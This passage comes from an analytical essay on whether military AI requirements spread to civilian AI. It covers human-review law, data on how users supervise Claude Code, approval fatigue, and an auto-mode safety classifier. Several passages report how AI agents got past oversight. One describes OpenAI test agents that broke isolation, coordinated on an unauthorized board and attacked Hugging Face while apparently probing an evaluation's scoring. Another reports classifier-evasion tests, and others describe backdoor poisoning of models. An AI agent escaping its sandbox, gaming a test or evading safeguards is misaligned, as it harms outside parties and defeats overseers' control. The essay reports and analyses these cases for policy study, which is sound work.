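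The text of Article 14 did not change, but the delay will have some lasting effects. A company that lawfully sells a type of high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years.

### Automated decisions in EU and British data law

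A separate and older rule covers decisions that software makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018, and Britain kept a near-identical version after leaving the EU. According to the law firm Freshfields, it largely prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already contained a similar rule.

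Whether Article 22 applies depends on what counts as a human decision. It applies if software rejects a loan application by itself, but not if a loan officer considers the software's advice before rejecting the application. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a body that helps London councils use technology, says review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely, meaningful and competent. An officer who accepts 300 recommendations in an afternoon without opening a file would presumably fail that standard.

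Britain has since loosened its version. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations make many more solely automated decisions, which it defines as those taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

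In practice this moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask. If software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person has to notice the mistake and complain. Ministers can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so a later government could loosen or tighten the test without a new act.

The law firm Slaughter and May says these provisions aim to create a more favourable regime for innovation. The Act also rewrites the rules on automated decisions by the police and intelligence services, but Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* presents this as extending the general regime to those services for consistency. On that reading, spillover would run in reverse, from civilian rules to security work.

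### Federal agencies and California

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. It told agencies to remove barriers to innovation, but it kept many of the protections in the Biden-era memo it replaced. Agencies must provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They must also build in a fail-safe where feasible. Senior officials can waive these requirements.

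The memo exempts national security systems and is otherwise only distantly connected to defence. It carries out an executive order that seeks American dominance in AI for national security, economic competitiveness and other goals. National security was therefore part of the case for adopting AI faster, but the memo did not use it to argue for less oversight of a benefits office. The General Services Administration's 2026 contract clause also requires suppliers to give agencies a means of human oversight.

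California moved towards more human review with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* sets out the law's two rules. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate it, the employer can't use the output.

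The second rule is better designed than a simple approval step because the reviewer has to look at evidence. Its weak point is that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so a company could claim that its managers only glance at the software's score.

The year before, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill. It would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*.

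The supporters' reasons were also about the workplace. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, cited "errors, bias, and misjudgments" in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), and his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill is meant to prevent abuses. A related law signed the same day, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

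### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the public data on how people use approvals in practice comes from Anthropic, which can observe sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it 750 times, this rose to over 40 percent. By default, Claude Code then asked before each action, so these users had chosen to change the setting.

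Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That fits the figures, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that go wrong more often. Interruptions are also not always oversight, since 17 percent of them happened when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

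The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this changed little. Only the longest 0.1% of turns grew much, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed to it as well as the models' abilities.

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. It judged that 73 percent had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent), although mistakes are presumably hardest to spot in complex tasks. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls came from software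 engineering, and all came from one company's customers, so the figures provide little evidence about how a bank uses another developer's agent.

By August, users were approving 97 percent of permission requests and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with approvals bypassed, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed approvals or told Claude not to ask again before running commands. Nearly half of command-line users had written rules to allow certain commands without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

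### Approval fatigue

Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97 percent doesn't by itself show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

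This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many harmless requests stop reading them. It is hard to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read properly. A programmer who reads every request would spend nearly three hours for each dangerous one she finds. At 100 requests a day, she would find one about every ten working days, and her care would appear to achieve nothing in between.

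The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The experiment probably gives a poor estimate of how often professionals miss danger, but the decline over a session is harder to attribute to these conditions.

People seem to pay more attention when requests for approval are less frequent and concern larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, though often they may simply have preferred another approach. If fatigue depends on the number of requests, a company could keep human approval useful by asking for it less often. A rule requiring approval of every strike could also lead an officer reviewing a long list of suggested targets to click reflexively, with far worse results.

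### Automatic checks instead of people

Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocks actions that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval each time.

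Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans from 14 August 2026. Large organisations still had to opt in at that point, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October it said most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the next week on those individual and small-team plans.

In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. Having a person review every command as well would have stopped only 6 more. The comparison covers only clearly dangerous commands. A person may be better at noticing that a harmless-looking command isn't what the company wants, and the experiment's results don't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones.

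Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first, and still missed 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

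Anthropic has a commercial interest in more autonomous agents, because an agent that runs for hours does more paid work. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft also like to argue that models can do more than people ask of them.

Commercial motives seem to help explain why AI coding tools now ask for human approval less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature was first released, explained that constant approval requests meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who, before auto mode was available, had built his own prototype to send only sensitive actions to a person for review. He now uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but still checks Claude's reviews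 of colleagues' work by hand. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, called Auto-review.

The timing also makes a military explanation less likely. When Anthropic gave programmers' agents more freedom by making auto mode the default, the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems after a dispute in which Anthropic had refused to drop its limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic could have learned something useful from its earlier defence work, but programmers' impatience is enough to explain the change.

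### The attack on Hugging Face

Removing approvals makes safety depend more on the limits that people set beforehand. Such limits failed in July 2026 during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August.

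METR, which tests frontier models, published the findings of its investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked than to steal the answers.

No team could have approved every action of 1,200 agents, and a person who saw only one agent's command might not have recognised it as part of an attack. OpenAI relied on isolation instead. The isolation failed, and OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

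The test was OpenAI's own, and METR's explanation doesn't involve a military requirement. The incident is still relevant to armed forces because a weapon operating without a communications link depends on the same kind of limits, and its operators may learn of a failure even later.

### Does unapproved action in war make it acceptable elsewhere?

Military demand could also influence civilian AI without any shared contract or code. If people get used to weapons that fire without human approval, they might object less when software rejects a loan application on its own. This is the normalization claim, and three kinds of evidence would support it.

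The most direct evidence of a normalization effect would come from an experiment. Researchers could describe an army's autonomous weapons to half of a random sample and an unrelated subject to the other half, then ask everyone whether an employer's software should be able to fire people without human review. Greater acceptance in the first group would show the effect. A survey could also follow the same people before and after a war in which such weapons were prominent. Less direct evidence would be a lawmaker or product designer citing military practice as a reason to drop a civilian approval step.

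In a 2016 article on the "killer robots" debate, the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported survey experiments showing that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them. He did not test whether this change in opinion carried over to civilian uses. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09.

The second study, which he published with Lauren Kahn, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in 2023, compared attitudes to autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence in 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of every use except weapons, and opposition to the military uses grew slightly over the two years. If acceptance spread easily between military and civilian uses, attitudes to weapons and surgery should have moved more closely together. But both surveys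 came before ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran, so opinion may have changed since.

The documentary evidence doesn't support the claim any better. The stated reasons for the four changes in law were innovation, cost, late standards and harm to workers. Newsom signed SB 947 on the day Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. The timing was a coincidence, but it shows that the United States can expand military autonomy while its most populous state restricts autonomy at work. Official reasons might not reflect a slower change in attitudes, and the talk of speed in national AI policy could contribute to such a change.

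Programmers appear to have grown used to letting AI agents act without approval. After using Claude Code hundreds of times with few problems, they stopped asking it to wait for permission. Military staff who use such agents may do the same, which would spread civilian habits to the armed forces.

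## Reasons to think military requirements stay in the military

Law and secrecy can limit how much military demand changes civilian AI. Armies also need some technology that offices don't, and they tend to adopt commercial AI long after companies do. Each of these barriers has gaps, mostly because one frontier model can serve both an army and a bank.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exclusion applies to private companies as well as governments. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies it on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each member country and that public international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*).

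The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who built it. Suppose an army buys software that finds vehicles in drone footage. The Act doesn't cover the army's use. If border police borrow the software for a month, the Act can apply, because the recital extends it to military systems used "temporarily or permanently for other purposes" (quoted in European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance*, 2025). The law firm CMS also cites border management as an example of a use that can bring an exempt system under the Act.

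This is a good argument for separation, because a supplier can't use the military exemption to sell an army's software to hospitals.

Products sold for both military and civilian use are harder to separate. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, their suppliers must comply with the Act, but armed forces can still use them for excluded purposes. Because the recital covers these products, Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* overstates the gap when it reports that the Act does not "explicitly address" dual-use systems. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law and isn't binding by itself. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, notes that national security is also hard to distinguish from public security. For example, a police unit tracking a suspected terrorist could plausibly claim to be protecting either.

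The Act also regulates what a product does, regardless of why its developer made it that way. If a defence ministry persuaded a developer to make its general model refuse fewer requests, Article 2(3) would not stop the developer from selling that model to everyone, as long as it met the ordinary civilian rules.

### Classified data and the models trained on it

Classification is a more physical barrier, because staff may handle secret material only on approved networks and can't copy it to the computers used to train public models. The Pentagon pays heavily for this separation. Toh and Ayoub report that separate infrastructure for sensitive defence and intelligence work is worth tens of billions of dollars, on top of a contract worth up to $9 billion for the department's general cloud computing.

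Models trained on secrets will probably also stay in the military. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) explains that attackers can extract training data from a model by studying its answers. If a developer retrained a model on intelligence reports and released it to the public, a customer might be able to recover parts of the reports. A security officer therefore has a strong reason to keep the retrained weights on the classified network.

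Classification contains know-how less effectively, since an engineer can apply a lesson from secret work without revealing the secret. The barrier is also weaker for GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work and relies on companies' promises not to train their public models on its data.

Secrecy also makes separation difficult to confirm, because any document that showed a military method entering a civilian product might itself be classified.

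### Target recognition and language models

Targeting software and drones have mostly relied on object detection, a narrow kind of computer vision. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each one a label and a confidence score, such as "truck, 87 percent". It learns from large numbers of labelled images and can't write a letter or book a flight. An army that pays for a better tank detector therefore produces very little that a frontier developer could use in an office agent.

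Military data is often too specialised to reuse. Courtney (2026), a US Navy engineering officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that a model trained on the Navy's sonar recordings is not useful to the Army without Army data, and it would presumably be even less useful to a hospital. Military software also has to work when people are trying to fool it. Steckler recounts how US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Few warehouses need a camera that can detect people disguised in these ways.

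More routine military software is easier to reuse. Courtney gives the example of a model that predicts when Air Force engines need maintenance, which the Navy might adapt for ship turbines. An airline could also want such a model.

Armed forces now use frontier models as well, which is the bigger problem for this argument. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a shift from narrow vision tools to software that combines data and helps with targeting and planning. Maven has made this shift. Claude sped up the work of the people using Maven, a task much closer to ordinary office work than spotting a tank is.

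The technology therefore keeps military and civilian AI largely separate in object recognition, but much less so in planning and paperwork. The separation in object recognition may not last, because developers are trying to build drone software that combines images with reasoning in language. So far, though, Steckler says such software remains largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

### A customer that buys late

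Military AI today is mostly spin-on (civilian technology adopted by the military), at least in office work. GenAI.mil offers adapted commercial products, and its agent builder came from Google. A customer that adopts finished products has less influence on their design than one that pays for a new technology from the start, as the Air Force did with numerical control.

Steckler's study, which the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026, explains why adoption is slow. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry, universities and the Ukrainian armed forces, and used autonomous drones as his main case. He sorts the barriers to adoption into eight overlapping groups.

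| Barrier | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Waymo's self-driving cars have over 500,000 hours of driving data to learn from, and military drones have nothing comparable |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though some units had stopped taking the drones to war |
| Bureaucracy | A programme meant to deliver thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds |
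| Politics | Congress repeatedly blocked the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone |
| Industry | Chinese drones make up 90 percent of the US commercial market |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy couldn't use it in operations until 2019 |
| Integration | A warship's captain delayed an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis |
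| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to strike |

A company can copy software far more easily than it can build drones. Steckler expects software-only AI to spread more easily than drones, but still to run into technical limits, institutional habits and integration problems.

Courtney's figures suggest he is right. The January 2026 strategy memo calls for new models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, but approving software for a military network routinely takes three to six months. The Army may need a second approval before it can use the same software in the field. If a model comes out in January and soldiers first use it in June, companies will have been sending the developer complaints and requests for five months, and the developer may already be training the next version.

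Some accounts of the military lagging behind in AI are out of date. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) found "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important US defence needs, and contrasted this with the close ties between AI companies and the armed forces in China. Six months later the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. But in November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, of the "lagging pace" at which the military buys innovative technology.

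Suppliers can also influence the military. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* warns that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal could change what a country's armed forces can do. This concern would make little sense if the military could easily make its suppliers design whatever it wanted.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that national security AI and civilian AI are permanently diverging, but it describes flows in both directions at SpaceX. The company supplies Grok to its defence customers, and it puts Starlink, its satellite network, which the military uses for communications, in the same business as the social network X. The second flow concerns the infrastructure a company owns and gives no sign that military demand changed how Grok behaves for the public, so it is not spillover as defined here.

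The main weakness of the argument from slow adoption is that the Pentagon can make demands much faster than it can install software. Hegseth needed only a memo to order "any lawful use" terms, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business within weeks of refusing them. Steckler also expects a total war with a country such as China to reduce most of the barriers to adoption. Any separation that depends on slow purchasing could therefore weaken when military demand is strongest.

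### Military demand for more control

A military preference for less human control could spread to civilian AI, but armed forces also have reason to want more control than most companies do, because an enemy may try to hijack their machines.

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, tried to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. Its researchers used formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program follows a written specification. For the earlier program that copies a name into 16 bytes of memory, a tester might try the lengths 5, 16 and 200, while a proof would establish that no length from 0 to 255 can write past the end.

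The programme's vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional hackers broke into the original systems without much difficulty. The researchers then replaced critical software with verified code, and the hackers had six weeks to try again, with more access than a real attacker would normally get. In the helicopter test, they started with control of the part of the computer that ran the camera but still couldn't reach the flight controls.

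This result is impressive, but it covers only what the researchers could specify. They could specify that the camera software must never send commands to the flight controls, but nobody can completely define what an ambulance looks like in mathematical terms, so nobody can prove that an image model will always recognise one. The method could still help with the software around an AI agent. For example, a company might prove that its pharmacy agent can never place an order unless the system has recorded a pharmacist's approval. That would make the approval step much harder to bypass by accident, although the pharmacist could still approve orders without reading them.

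The Pentagon has asked for control in its policies as well. In 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles have less force than a test a system must pass, and the Government Accountability Office's small survey suggests that some projects don't follow them closely.

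Testing is a stronger argument because US law requires field trials of weapons "under realistic combat conditions". Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. According to Courtney, the Pentagon's manual for testing AI also requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well because it had memorized the answers.

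Military demand doesn't always lead to careful testing. Ukraine has cut its approval process for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Such fast approval makes sense for a cheap drone that soldiers can throw away if it fails, but it is a poor model for software that thousands of people use to make plans.

### Cuts to the testing office and a Senate bill

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its operational testing office to cut its staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf said the office's size was cut by half. The figures may differ because one includes contractors. Either cut would be a large loss of independent testers just before the Pentagon hired four frontier developers.

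When DefenseScoop asked how the department had vetted the four companies' models, an official said it was using "risk management practices" and gave few details. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first AI centre, called the answer a "missed opportunity" to say that the department would test the models with the companies. Khlaaf said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the department had taken with these contracts. These doubts weaken the claim that military customers will make AI developers more careful.

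Congress has moved towards stricter requirements. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill from the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, and give the department 180 days to write rules that require them to:

- disclose who can access a model's weights, and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without a prompt
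- report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- confirm at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate.

The four prototype agreements of 2025 exceed the bill's threshold if it applies to their $200 million ceilings, but fall far short if it applies to the $2 million initially obligated under each. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The annual defence bill that the House passed in July includes a separate programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

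If such rules worked, they would probably reach beyond the military. A developer that uses the same weights for several customers can't protect them from theft for the Pentagon alone, and an engineer who discovers that a model evades its safeguards has learned something about the public version too. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) similarly suggests that AI security requirements Congress had already ordered in the 2026 defence policy law may become standard outside national security.

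That would be spillover towards more control, so it counts against separation even though many civilian customers would welcome it. The effect might be modest, though, because weights are extremely valuable and developers would want to protect them even without military customers.

### A proposal to keep the models apart

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker suggest that governments may still need to separate military AI from commercial AI. They have three main objections to using commercial general-purpose models, which they call foundation models, in military systems.

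Commercial models learn from huge collections of text and images that include information about real people. An enemy could use such a model to identify or track those people, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that no method reliably removes the data after training.

They also worry about sabotage. Someone could publish misleading material online and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. The model might then behave normally until a particular phrase or situation triggers a hidden fault.

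Finally, developers can't trace everything that went into a commercial model, including the web pages it learned from and the judgments of the people who rated its answers. Military and safety-critical systems normally require records of what went into them. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore want governments to assess whether they can build military models without commercial sources. The researchers acknowledge that these models would still make mistakes and could still leak their training data.

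The proposal is mainly meant to keep civilian weaknesses from reaching the military. But it would also block several ways military requirements could reach civilian AI, because a separate military model would share neither pretraining nor weights with a public one. People and ideas could still move between military and civilian projects.

The main difficulty with a separate military model is cost. The Pentagon would need its own supply of chips, data and researchers, and its model would probably fall behind the commercial ones. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that smaller models built for one military purpose can do better at that purpose, and these would be much cheaper. But the Pentagon currently wants each new commercial model within 30 days, so it has no plan to do without them. Adapting a shared model for government use, as with Claude Gov, is cheaper than building a separate one, but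 the adapted version inherits any flaws in the original training.

### How to tell separation from spillover

If military requirements stay in the military, changing them should have little effect on civilian AI. This is hard to test because many other things affect civilian AI at the same time, but some observations would still favour one explanation over the other.

| What to check | Separation | Spillover |
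|---|---|---|
| How often public models refuse requests, and how often agents ask for approval | Developers change at similar times, with or without Pentagon contracts | Developers with Pentagon contracts change first or further |
| Training and testing records for public models | No military tasks or scores | Military tasks or scores influence the model that goes on sale |
| Full text of the contracts | Work ends with a separate military version | The Pentagon asks for a change to the general model |
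| Code and product histories | The civilian feature came first, or developers built it independently | Code written for a military order appears later in a civilian product |

Researchers could run the first check without access to secrets by giving public models the same few hundred tasks every month and recording what each model refuses and when it stops to ask for approval. Anthropic is a rough comparison because it is excluded from Pentagon work. If agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI became steadily less likely to ask for approval while Anthropic's did not, military demand would be a more plausible cause. The early evidence points away from that explanation, since Anthropic has also made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

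Anthropic is a comparison group of only one company, and it already differed from its competitors before the dispute. Training records would be much better evidence. An outside auditor with access to them could check whether a developer had used a military test to choose its next public model, without publishing the test.
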